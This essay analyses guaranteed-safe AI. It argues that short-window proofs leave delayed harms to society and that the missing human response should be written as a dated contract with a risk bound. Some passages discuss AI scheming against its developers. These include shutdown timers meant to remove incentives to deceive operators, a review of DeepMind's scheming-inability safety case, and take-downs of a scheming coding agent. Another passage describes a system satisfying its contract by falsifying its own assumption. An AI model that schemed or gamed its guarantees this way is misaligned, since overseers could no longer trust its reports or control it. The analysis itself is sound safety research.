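# Relying on society to detect and correct delayed harms from AI

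## Why short-window guarantees leave later harms to society

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety before it acts in the world. Engineers would formally describe the system's surroundings, specify what must not happen there, and prove that the system complies, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that it does not. This differs from the usual practice of testing a system on many examples and patching the failures. Some researchers in this area would limit each guarantee to a short period, which in one design is a matter of days. Many harms take longer than that to show. An infection incubates before it causes symptoms, and a bad loan can look sound for a year before the borrower defaults. If the damage appears after the guarantee expires, people and institutions outside the AI system have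 to stop it.

A *delayed harm* is one whose cause occurs during the period the guarantee covers but whose damage appears later. The *response assumption* is the premise, stated or not, that people or institutions will notice a delayed harm and stop it before it becomes intolerable.

### What the guarantee consists of

The approach got its name and general form from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David "davidad" Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and fourteen colleagues. The paper describes three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the AI's environment that can be used to work out the effects of a given action. The *safety specification* states what must not happen in that environment. The *verifier* proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification, or puts a bound on the chance that it doesn't. A powerful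 AI would propose outputs, and only those that passed the verifier would reach the outside world.

A safety guarantee holds only relative to its world model, as the forum essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* illustrates. Under a set of driving rules known as RSS, one can prove that a car will not cause accidents if the other drivers obey the law, no pedestrian jumps out where the car cannot dodge, and the sensors read correctly. A drunk driver who runs a red light can still wreck the car, and the proof remains valid because it assumed that other drivers obey the law.

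A guarantee also doesn't have to promise that harm is impossible. Agustin Martinez Suñe, replying to a critic of the approach, pointed out that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm, so the goal is not a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025): a proof that there is at most a 1% chance of some component's temperature exceeding 15°C during its operation. The world model behind such a bound can be imprecise and still sound, as long as the outcomes it allows include what actually happens. For example, a model that implies only that the temperature will stay under 50°C is sound if the temperature does stay under 50°C.

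The phrase about the course of operation matters as much in that example as the 1%, because a bound on harm has to cover some stretch of time. That stretch is the *verification window*. A *short-window guarantee* is a proof or bound that covers only harm within a limited window.

### Why designers shorten the window

One reason is that errors accumulate. According to a footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, confidence of 1 − ε for a single step falls to (1 − ε)^n over n steps. If a world model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong on any given day, confidence that it has held up throughout a week is 0.999^7, or 99.3%. Over thirteen weeks it falls to 91.3%, and over a year to 69.4%, which makes the guarantee of little use for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

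Longer windows also make the proofs harder. If ten different things can happen each day, a week contains ten million possible sequences of events and thirteen weeks contain 10^91. Verifiers group similar states together instead of listing every sequence, which makes the resulting bound looser. davidad accepts a trade-off between computing time and the tightness of the bound. He expects the bounds to stay sound, and says that if they are too loose to justify confidence in a plan, the plan never leaves the box. With a long window, it may be that no plan passes.

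davidad has a further reason, which concerns the AI's incentives. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes building in a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button. As he explains elsewhere, a system with such a timer has no terms in its reward function that depend on what happens after the timer expires. Seizing resources or deceiving the operators would have to pay off within days to be worth anything to it, which rules out most of the long schemes that worry people about advanced AI.

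Some results do not weaken with time in this way. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a set of notes on a theorem by Bengio and colleagues, describes a bound on the probability of harm that holds at every time step at once. The bound requires the true theory of the world to be among the candidate theories and to start with some positive weight. If the true theory is not among them, the bound does not hold, even in a weaker form. This condition is demanding over a week and harder to meet over a decade, because more can happen that none of the candidate theories anticipated.

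The position paper's practical proposal is to deploy a system for a finite period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification for redeployment. davidad's design has two layers. Top-level agents run for days, and human operators decide whether to redeploy them. The top-level agents hand most tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits, and automatically decide whether to redeploy those narrower agents.

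The proposal limits how long the AI acts, which is separate from the verification window, or how far ahead the verifier searches for damage. Engineers could let a system run for a week and check the consequences of that week over the following year. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* leans toward this approach in principle, since one of its criteria is that the world model should cover all relevant future effects. But a year-long check needs a world model that covers the whole year, and the uncertainty that accumulates over that year removes most of what the designers gained by having the AI act for a shorter period. Designers are therefore tempted to shorten the verification window as well.

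### The argument over short windows

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson doubted that guarantees would be available for more than "short periods of time." His broader objection is that a proof about symbols may not carry over to the physical things they represent. Engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would run as programmed, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Ammann quotes Dickson's remark about short periods and takes the worry to be that such guarantees would be too impractical to use.

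She replies that short-window guarantees could still be very useful. She grants that nobody yet knows over what horizons a policy can be verified to be safe. A shorter horizon makes each check easier but means the next one is due sooner, and the right balance will depend on the setting. She then describes a design that needs only short checks, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system while a conservative baseline controller stands by. The verifier has to show only that for the next couple of steps the system will stay in a state from which the baseline controller could bring it back to safety, not that the advanced controller will always keep it safe. If two more steps are forecast to take the system out of that recoverable region, the baseline controller takes over at the next step.

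For example, a car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. When the car is 65 metres from the wall, the verifier looks ahead in two one-second steps. After one second the car will be 45 metres away and still able to stop, but after two it will be 25 metres away and unable to. The advanced controller therefore gets one more second before the brakes come on, and the car stops 5 metres short of the wall. A two-second look-ahead is thus enough to protect the car indefinitely.

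This answers Dickson's point well, but it depends on the braking distance already accounting for the long-run future. Someone has worked out in advance what the baseline controller can do from every state, and the two-second check relies on that knowledge. A short window is enough when a backup is known to be able to undo whatever the system may have started. It is not clear what could serve as that backup once a harm has left the system and is spreading through a population.

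In an earlier forum exchange, a commenter warned that an AI held to very conservative safety constraints would either do nothing or lock the world into whatever path looked least harmful. davidad replied that doing nothing was the more likely failure, and that his framework should penalise lock-in. As a fail-safe against lock-in, he proposed time-bounded utility functions, meaning that the system's objective would count nothing beyond a set date. Joe Collman asked whether this would also "throw out any acceptability guarantee for outcomes beyond the time-bound", though he said he had not thought about it in any detail. On the face of it, it would. If the objective counts nothing after the cut-off, it gives the system no reason to scheme about the later world or to leave it in good order. The safety specification would have to protect that later world, and it can't do so if it has the same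 cut-off.

### A chain of weekly windows

One possible way around this is to join many short windows end to end. Suppose an AI runs distribution for a large chain of plant nurseries. (Ammann lists supply chains among the areas well suited to the approach.) The specification forbids an outbreak of tree disease above a certain size, and the window is one week. In the exchange with Collman, davidad mentioned one catastrophic event per millennium as a possible risk threshold. Spread evenly, that allows a chance of about 1 in 52,000 per week, so each Monday the verifier must show that the chance of such an outbreak by Sunday is below that.

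In week 1 the AI moves its orders to a cheaper supplier, whose saplings carry an infection that shows no symptoms for twelve weeks. Lorries deliver the saplings to several hundred sites. No tree will die by Sunday, so the plan passes, and the certificate is correct. On each of the next eleven Mondays, the verifier searches seven days ahead from the current state of the world. No deaths are due in that time, so those certificates are also correct.

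In week 13 the trees start to die. If the world model includes the infection, the verifier finds that no plan keeps the outbreak under the limit and doesn't issue the certificate, so the AI shuts down. If the model leaves the infection out, the plan passes again. A few days later a runtime monitor (a program that compares incoming data with the model's predictions) detects dead trees that the model predicted would be alive, and switches the system to its safe mode. Either way the AI stops, but the disease keeps spreading because the saplings are in the ground and the infection has moved into the woods around them. Switching off the AI in week 1 would have prevented the outbreak, but by week 13 it only prevents further deliveries.

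In the version where the model includes the infection, every certificate issued was true and the shutdown worked as intended. Adding up the weekly risks would cover twelve windows, each with at most a 1 in 52,000 chance of a violation, and no violation occurred in any of them. The outbreak fell outside every window because it came too late for week 1's and the AI was already off by then.

A short window can block a delayed harm whenever the specification names an early sign of it. Had the engineers forbidden the shipment of untested saplings, the week 1 check would have failed and the outbreak would never have begun, so it is fair to object that they wrote a poor specification. Ammann takes this approach to dangerous viruses. Dickson had argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann answers that to guarantee a virus will not infect a human, it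 is enough to check whether any pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells could let it in, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. Nobody has to simulate the following months. However, the rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and somebody has to know beforehand what to forbid. Harms still get through when nobody recognised their early signs, or when people judged that ruling them out would sacrifice too much.

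For later harms, the simplex design suggests testing whether the world is still recoverable after the week 1 deliveries. A backup program that reroutes lorries cannot recover it, but a plant-health agency that traces and burns the saplings might. Calling the state recoverable therefore means relying on the agency as the car relied on its brakes. Engineers can measure a braking distance, but the design includes no comparable figure for the agency.

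### How much of this the founding texts say

The founding texts do not describe later harms as being left to society. They describe runtime monitors, backup systems and checks before redeployment. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, regulators audit the assumptions behind a guarantee rather than catch harm that turns up later. The closest thing to human correction is the shutdown timer in *A list of core AI safety problems*, which lets "human stakeholders" change course periodically, provided the specification is good enough to keep most people physically and mentally intact. Changing course affects what the AI does next, but it does not recall the saplings already sent out.

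Ammann sketches a large public defence, a "civilisational immune system" that would scan for dangerous genetic sequences and supply antibodies at the point of care. She suggests that verified AI might help to build it, but says that it is beyond current capabilities. The guarantees do not depend on it.

So the claim that short-window guarantees rely on public institutions is mostly an inference, drawn from the structure of the guarantee, about what else must be true for the world to be safe after the window. One feature of davidad's design strengthens this inference. He recommends that the world model carry a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour, meaning uncertainty to which the modeller assigns no probabilities, to stop the AI from planning around people or steering them. But a proof in such a model has to hold for a very wide range of human behaviour, including failure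 to notice an outbreak. The proof cannot assume a prompt response, so anyone who believes the later world will be safe because someone will step in is relying on an assumption from outside the proof.

Several bodies could help detect or correct delayed harms. The clinics, laboratories and health agencies that count cases of disease would have to detect a new infection. Auditors examine accounts and, increasingly, AI systems. Regulators can order a recall or close a business, and the press can publicize a problem that those responsible would rather keep quiet. Courts and markets usually respond later, since plaintiffs need an injury to sue over and investors need bad news before they sell.

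## Finding the assumption of a human response and stating it

The certificate for the nursery AI consists of a world model, a specification and a proof, none of which includes a plant-health agency. People who read the certificate as a promise of healthy woods next year are assuming, probably without noticing, that such an agency will respond to any harm. They tend to make this assumption when they interpret the date on which the specification stops counting harm, the word "recoverable", or the size below which a harm does not count. Once they find the missing premise, they can write it out and ask how far to trust it.

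### Where the assumption hides

When a specification covers a limited period, it matters whether the limit applies only to what the AI does or also to the harm that follows. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) distinguish these in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using the example of a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. Their *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) puts the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months below 1 in 10,000. But they count harm over the whole lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code, so a robot that kills someone in its sixth year counts against the claim. If they had applied the three-month limit to the harm as well,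 that death would not have counted, and the claim would have been easier to support without the robots being any safer.

The word "recoverable" has a precise meaning in the simplex design from Ammann's essay, because a known baseline controller does the recovering. Elsewhere, nobody can check a claim that a harm is recoverable unless the writer states who would do the recovering and with what. For example, an outsider can check the claim that an outbreak is recoverable by the plant-health agency, using forty inspectors and a legal power to burn private stock.

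The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify what the human does or when. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, the human might approve a plan, confirm a single transaction, watch a stream of activity or investigate after an incident. Each role comes with different information and a different delay, and someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

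The assumption of a human response is harder to spot in a threshold. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind had ruled out "severe harm" without defining it, so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Such a threshold is reasonable for a harm that stays the same size, but a growing harm can be below it today and far above it later. If the nursery specification allows an outbreak of up to 10,000 trees, 200 infected trees are within the limit, but if the number doubles every week, it will exceed the limit in the sixth week. Whoever calls those 200 trees acceptable is assuming that someone will stop the doubling. The words "single incident"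 can also exclude a harm that accumulates in small pieces over several years, since no single piece reaches the threshold.

### Writing it as a contract

Engineers have a standard form, the *assume-guarantee contract*, for promises that depend on someone else's conduct. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may pay out, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

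Formally, a contract is a triple (V, A, G). V is a set of variables describing the situation, A is the set of behaviours the contract assumes of the surroundings, and G is the set it promises. A component satisfies the contract if each of its possible behaviours is either in G or outside A, so it can break the promise only when the assumption fails.

For a delayed harm, the contract takes the form "if a named party notices the harm by time D and halts it by time L, the system is safe." The nursery's version, with dates chosen only for illustration, might be "If the national plant-health agency identifies the infection by the end of week 16 and stops its spread by the end of week 30, the outbreak will stay below 10,000 trees." This is clumsier than "recoverable" but much easier to dispute, because a sceptic can ask the agency how long its last few investigations took. L has to be based on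 how fast the disease spreads, regardless of the timetable the agency would prefer.

The contract names a party because nobody in particular is responsible for a duty assigned to society in general. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes naming the responsible party part of its procedure. An AI agent must attach to every action a machine-checkable proof that the action respects an agreement between two parties. The proofs still depend on assumptions, for instance that the descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate. When the parties sign, they record each remaining assumption and who has agreed to answer for it. A plant-health agency that has never heard of the nursery AI has not agreed to answer for any assumption.

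Ciliberto and colleagues also observe that compensation cannot undo every harm, so they prefer to prevent breaches. This narrows the list of parties that a contract for delayed harm can name. The contract can name a court only if the court can order something that stops the outbreak by week 30. Awarding damages five years later may do justice to the owners of the woods and make the nursery chain more careful next time, but it doesn't stop this outbreak.

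Xiao and colleagues call a contract *compatible* if at least one possible environment would meet its assumption. The nursery contract is compatible if one can merely imagine an agency that is fast enough. Hardly any public body would be a *valid environment*, because all of its possible behaviours must meet the assumption. For the actual agency, these include its behaviour in August, when half the inspectors are on holiday.

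### When the "if" part is false

A conditional statement of this kind is true whenever its "if" part is false, which logicians call *vacuous truth*. If the government had closed the plant-health agency last year, the agency would not identify the infection by week 16, so the nursery contract would hold even as the woods died. The contract excludes only a large outbreak after a prompt response, and allows the other three combinations of prompt or late response and small or large outbreak.

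People who verify hardware have known about this problem for decades. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. A system that never produces a request satisfies the rule. They quote researchers at IBM who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. The mistake is still common. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, searched their own catalogue of AI agent software for checks that pass when the thing they are meant to examine is missing. They found 47, all in code that had shipped and passed review.

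Under one definition that Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss, a formula is vacuous if someone could replace part of it with any other statement and it would still hold. An engineer could test for this by replacing "the outbreak will stay below 10,000 trees" with "no tree will ever die again" and running the verifier. If the contract still passes, the assumption never comes true anywhere in the world model. But the test can't detect an assumption that comes true in the model but not in reality. davidad's world model would allow for a wide range of human behaviour, including prompt responses, so the altered contract would fail and the original would count as meaningful, even in a country with no agency. Someone has to check separately whether the agency exists.

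A system can also make the "if" part false by its own actions. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises the owners a win if no player gets injured. When a match is going badly, the coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) also warns that a system can satisfy its specification vacuously if it can falsify the assumption. The nursery AI could do this without malice. A plan that sent the agency thousands of harmless alerts might be efficient on other grounds, and if the alerts made the inspectors miss week 16, the contract would still hold because its assumption would be false.

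Bloem and colleagues conclude that satisfying "assumptions imply guarantees" is a very incomplete standard for a desirable system. They want the system to help its surroundings meet the assumption where it can. The nursery AI could do this by recording the supplier and destination of every sapling, so that inspectors can trace a bad batch in an afternoon. They also want the system to do as well as possible after the assumption fails. Their example is a flight control system built for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When the 101st plane appears, a system that only satisfies its contract may stop serving any plane at all. Similarly, the nursery contract should have a second clause for the case where week 16 passes without a diagnosis.

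One of their technical remarks explains why the contract needs dates. Nobody can observe an open-ended assumption failing, because the event it predicts might still happen later. "Someone will notice" is open-ended, while "the agency will notice by week 16" fails if week 16 passes and the agency hasn't noticed. Even then, nobody can tell that the agency missed its deadline if nobody knows about the infection. To test D, the examiner therefore needs cases with a known starting date, such as past outbreaks that investigators have since traced to their origin, or infected plants that the examiner has placed in a sealed glasshouse for inspectors to find.

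### Does planning to monitor concede the point?

A critic replying to Ammann's essay thought planning for runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The objection is that a good proof should leave nothing to watch for, so people who insist on watching don't believe the proof. It applies with more force to disease surveillance and product recalls.

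The usual reply is defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several protective layers so that one can fail without causing disaster. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it, and proposes monitors because the world model may turn out to be wrong. Another participant in the same discussion described guaranteed-safe AI as supplying some layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes that other layers should cover. He added that if people agree with this, the name is a misnomer, because "guarantee" does not suggest layers with holes.

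The guarantees on offer are conditional, so one can consistently trust a proof while checking whether its conditions still hold. The critic is right that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee had no conditions. Xiao and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, which reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee. In the nursery case, the runtime monitor covers only the conditions inside the proof. These don't include the agency's budget and staffing, so someone would also have to watch the agency.

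Defence in depth has a drawback that its advocates mention less often. The second layer helps only to the extent that it works when the first has failed, so someone has to estimate the probability that it will.

### The end-to-end bound

No agency meets its deadlines every time, so the assumption needs a probability. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) adds probabilities to assume-guarantee contracts for machines that combine software with physical parts. A much simpler calculation is enough for a short-window guarantee.

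An intolerable harm can come about in two ways. It can happen inside the window, and the proof limits the chance of that to e. Or a delayed harm can leave the window, with a chance of at most q, and society can then fail to contain it, with a chance of at most u. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, which gives:

total risk ≤ e + q × u

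Suppose a system's proved risk, e, is one in a million, the chance that a delayed harm leaves the window is one in a thousand, and society fails to contain one such harm in ten, so u is 0.1. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, and the total is 0.000101, about a hundred times the proved risk.

In this example, a better proof barely lowers the total. Making e ten times smaller reduces it from 0.000101 to 0.0001001, less than 1%, while halving u reduces it by almost half. If the system runs for a year in weekly windows with these figures, the bound grows to about 1 in 190. Counting e alone would give about 1 in 19,000.

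The bound also gives the response people would need to keep a risk at a level they are willing to accept. The nursery AI's weekly limit was about 1 in 52,000. To meet that limit with e and q as before, u would have to be 0.018 or less, so the plant-health agency would need to contain more than 98% of the outbreaks that got past the verifier.

Only e comes from the proof. The verifier searches seven days ahead, so it provides no evidence about q. Someone has to estimate q from other evidence, such as how often a change of supplier has brought in a slow disease before. An engineer with no such evidence would have to set q at 1, and the bound would then be roughly u. Estimating u mostly means comparing how quickly a harm grows with how quickly people respond.

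### Why society's past record is the wrong figure

The verifier has changed which harms reach society, so u can't be taken from history. Even if society has caught 95% of comparable harms before they became intolerable, it doesn't follow that u is 0.05.

Suppose that of every 100 harms, 90 show themselves early and society catches all of them. The other 10 are delayed and society catches half, for a total of 95 out of 100. If a verifier blocks every harm that would appear within its window, the 90 early ones never happen. Society then catches 5 of the 10 delayed harms that remain, so the relevant success rate is 50% and u is 0.5. In the earlier example, this moves the bound from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

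This is a selection effect. The agency is as competent as it was, but it no longer gets the easy cases, so better verification makes the human response look worse. An imperfect verifier produces a milder version of the same effect. If it blocked only 72 of the 90 early harms, 28 harms would get through and society would catch 23 of them, or 82%. When society catches every early harm, as here, the size of the error is one divided by the share of harms that are delayed. The historical record is therefore most misleading where delayed harms have been rare, which is also where it looks most reassuring.

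The figure could be worse than 50% if the verifier and the agency miss the same infections. One of the faulty checks that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe was meant to catch invented legal citations. Its search pattern was built from the same list of references used to validate the citations, so it skipped any fabricated case cited from a law reporter that was not on the list. Plant inspectors who test for listed diseases would similarly miss an unlisted one. If the engineers took their specification from the agency's list, an infection that passed the verifier would have a good chance of passing the inspectors too.

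Selection can also work in the other direction. If a specification banned the most dangerous shipments outright, the only delayed harms left might be ones that spread slowly, and the agency might do well against those. Either way, the evidence for u has to come from harms that would have passed verification. A practical way to collect it is to review past cases, exclude those a seven-day check would have blocked, and score the response on the rest.

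### The missing premise in two safety cases

The two safety cases already mentioned also had to address the same missing premise, although neither is a guaranteed-safe design with a proof. They show what the premise looks like in practice.

DeepMind argued in its safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued partly that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, much of the argument depended on this premise, and the case did not support it. DeepMind had not specified how long an intervention would take, who had the authority to approve one, or how a concern would reach that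 person. In the contract's terms, it had not given D or L, or named the party.

The reviewers' examples show why the omission matters. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. An overseer who found the fault that evening would have been too late to prevent the loss. The reviewers did call DeepMind's case unusually explicit about its structure, and they could not tell whether the company had relied on it for a deployment decision or meant it as research.

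RobotCorp's safety case originally took its premise about oversight from DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the review, withdrew the premise because it contained nothing measurable. "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case," they write. They replaced it with a set of controls, including a take-down, in which the company suspends the coding agent and withdraws its code when someone confirms that the agent is scheming.

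They then raise the obvious objection that a take-down cannot prevent harm that has already happened. They answer by moving the main check earlier. The agent's code has to pass review before it joins the product, so if review catches a problem, the delay comes before the code can hurt anyone. If a problem is found later, the company traces everything the agent has contributed since the last clean version, removes it from every build and holds it for checking.

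Suspending the agent does nothing about the code in robots that customers already own. Barrett and colleagues would audit the shipped versions and recall products if necessary, with physical limits on the robots as further protection. They record whatever risk remains as unresolved. They have no measurements yet of how long any of this takes, and they want evidence from setting off a real alarm and timing the take-down. They list the speed of detection in a register of things the decision-maker does not fully understand, and note that the decision depends on it.

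## Calculating whether a response can arrive in time

A six-hour take-down would be quick enough for some faults in a robot's code and far too slow for others, depending on how fast the harm grows and how large it is when someone recognises it. A short formula uses these two factors to calculate how much time people have left to respond. Finding realistic numbers for the formula is harder, because response times vary widely and detecting weak signals quickly also means raising false alarms.

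### Where the time goes

Before a harm stops growing, someone has to notice it, confirm what it is, decide on a response and carry it out, and then the response has to take effect. In the nursery case, a forester reports dying trees and a laboratory confirms the infection. The plant-health agency decides which sites to clear, perhaps after a dispute with the owners over compensation. Crews burn the stock, and some weeks later the number of infected trees stops rising.

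*Detection latency* is the time from when the harm starts until someone able to raise the alarm recognizes it. *Response latency* is the time from that recognition until the harm stops growing. If the forester blames the brown leaves on drought, detection latency has not ended.

Published response times often leave out the last stage, in which the response takes effect. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, timed 41 public health emergencies in five countries. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to complete a set of early actions, such as sending an investigation team and starting countermeasures. The measured time ends when officials complete those actions, but the outbreak may still be growing then, so the figure is a minimum for response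 latency.

A chain of fairly reliable stages can also be unreliable as a whole. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) applied the same targets to 1,435 disease events in Thailand. Officials met the detection target in 85% of events, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%, but met all three in only 50%. That is close to the 52% expected if delays at each stage were independent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 0.52).

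### The time allowance

Suppose a harm doubles in size every d days, its *doubling time*. Its *detection size* is how large it has become when someone recognises it, and its *tolerable size* is the largest harm that the safety specification accepts. If nothing stops it, then t days after recognition its size is:

detection size × 2^(t/d)

The response is in time if this is still no larger than the tolerable size when growth stops. Dividing both sides by the detection size and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the longest response latency that keeps the harm within its limit, which is the *time allowance*:

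time allowance = d × log2(tolerable size / detection size)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two sizes. If the tolerable size is 100 times the detection size, that number is 6.6, and the time people have to respond depends only on d.

| Doubling time | Allowance if the limit is 100 times the detection size | Allowance if the limit is 1,000 times the detection size |
| --- | --- | --- |
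| 30 minutes | 3.3 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 3 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 years | 13 years | 20 years |

The right-hand column shows the effect of improving detection tenfold, so that someone recognises the harm at a tenth of its former size. This always gives responders 3.3 more doubling times, which is more than six years for a harm that doubles every two years but only 100 minutes for one that doubles every 30 minutes. That may not be long enough to reach the right officials by telephone.

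The formula also shows that the nursery contract has the wrong dates. It requires the agency to identify the infection by the end of week 16 and stop its spread by the end of week 30, which leaves 14 weeks for the response. If 200 trees are infected when the agency identifies the infection and the number doubles every week, the agency has 5.6 weeks before the outbreak reaches 10,000 trees. An agency that met both deadlines exactly could still end up with more than three million infected trees. The week 30 deadline would be early enough only if the infection took at least two and a half weeks to double.

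Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, offer a check on the formula. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated the Code-Red worm, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses per second, out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. This gives a doubling time of about 14 minutes. The researchers counted a defence as fully effective if it held the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines, or 3,600. Starting from one infected machine, the worm would reach that limit after 11.8 doublings, or about 2 hours 40 minutes.

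In the simulation, a filter that recognised the worm's code had to be working within about two hours of the first infection. The simulated limit is stricter partly because Moore and colleagues planned for an outbreak that spread faster than 95% of those simulated. They counted from the first infection, so the two hours had to include detecting the worm, informing everyone who ran a filter and switching the filters on.

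### Too fast, or recognised too late

Fast doubling alone can make a harm spread too quickly for a response to arrive in time. In the same simulations, a worm that tried 1,000 addresses per second left two minutes for the whole reaction, which is too short for any procedure that includes a meeting.

The response to a slower harm can also come too late if nobody recognises the harm until it has passed its tolerable size. The ratio in the formula is then below one and its logarithm is negative, so no time is left for a response, however many staff an agency has.

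This happens easily when a harm has a silent period, because the detection size has to include harm that nobody has seen yet. Trees in the nursery example show no symptoms for twelve weeks after infection. If the infection doubles every two weeks, it doubles six times in that period, so about 64 trees have been infected for every one that has died. Suppose the agency identifies the disease when 100 trees have died. About 6,400 trees are already infected, so the allowance before the outbreak reaches 10,000 trees is nine days, not the 13 weeks calculated from deaths alone. If the infection doubles every week instead, there are about 4,096 infections for every death, and the outbreak passes 10,000 trees before the third tree dies.

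The right remedy depends on which problem the agency has. If an outbreak is already over the limit when the agency first hears of it, more inspectors and faster burning won't help, and only testing healthy-looking saplings would. If a harm doubles every few minutes, better tests gain little time, and the agency needs an automatic brake that doesn't wait for a person.

### Slowing the growth is not enough

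The formula assumes that growth stops when the response takes effect. If the response only slows growth, the harm still reaches its limit, but later. For example, consider a harm that doubles every three days and would otherwise reach its limit on day 20. If a measure introduced on day 10 lengthens the doubling time to six days, the remaining ten days become twenty, and the harm reaches its limit on day 30.

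To stop an outbreak from growing, a response has to reduce the average number of new infections per existing infection to less than one. If each infected tree infects three others, preventing half of those infections leaves 1.5, and the outbreak keeps growing. The response has to prevent more than two thirds of them.

Code-Red shows how sharp this threshold can be. Besides the filter, Moore and colleagues simulated a blacklist, which blocks each infected machine's address some time after the machine is infected. The blacklist contained the worm if that delay was under 20 minutes. With any longer delay, the worm would eventually have reached every vulnerable machine, because an infected machine tries 12,000 addresses in 20 minutes, and on average about one of them belongs to a vulnerable machine. The filter could take six times as long and still contain the worm because one update to it stopped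 every copy. How late a response can arrive therefore depends on the kind of response.

Growth can also continue through gaps in coverage. In one set of simulations, the 100 best-connected internet providers all filtered the worm, which blocked 99.7% of the paths between machines. A worm ten times as aggressive as Code-Red could still reach 18% of the vulnerable machines through the remaining paths, however quickly the providers reacted.

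Slowing a harm is still worthwhile if a way to stop it is coming. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how fast any machine may contact new ones, which could slow a worm up to tenfold but would leave its growth exponential. They thought specialists would need at least 24 hours to develop a way to remove a worm from infected machines, so a slowdown that lasted until then could be decisive. An engineer who counts on a slowdown should be able to say what measure will follow it and when.

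### Why the average response time misleads

Response latency varies, and the slow cases are often very slow. A common model for such delays is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Suppose response latency has a median of 10 days and a log standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of responses then take between 4 and 27 days. The 20-day allowance is 0.69 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, so 24% of responses exceed it.

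The response would be late about one time in four, even though the mean of this distribution, 16.5 days, is three and a half days less than the allowance. The assumed spread is realistic. In the emergencies that Bochner and colleagues studied, the early response took a median of 8 days and the middle half took between 4 and 15 days, which fits a log standard deviation of about 1.

Exponential growth makes the slow cases worse. The slowest tenth of these responses take more than 36 days. If the harm doubles every three days, it will have doubled twelve times by day 36 and be about 40 times over its limit. A few late responses can therefore account for most of the total damage. Many engineers who run computer services track the average time to repair a failure, which has a similar problem. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations at Google to show that this average is "poorly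 suited for decision making" about such incidents.

The engineer needs the probability that the response takes longer than the allowance. By the end-to-end bound, the nursery AI could meet its weekly risk limit only if the agency failed in no more than 1.8% of cases. With a 20-day allowance, the agency could achieve this by cutting its median response time from ten days to about two and a half with the same spread, or by keeping the ten-day median and becoming much more predictable, with a log standard deviation of 0.33. In this example, halving either the median or the spread would cut the failure rate from 24% to 8%.

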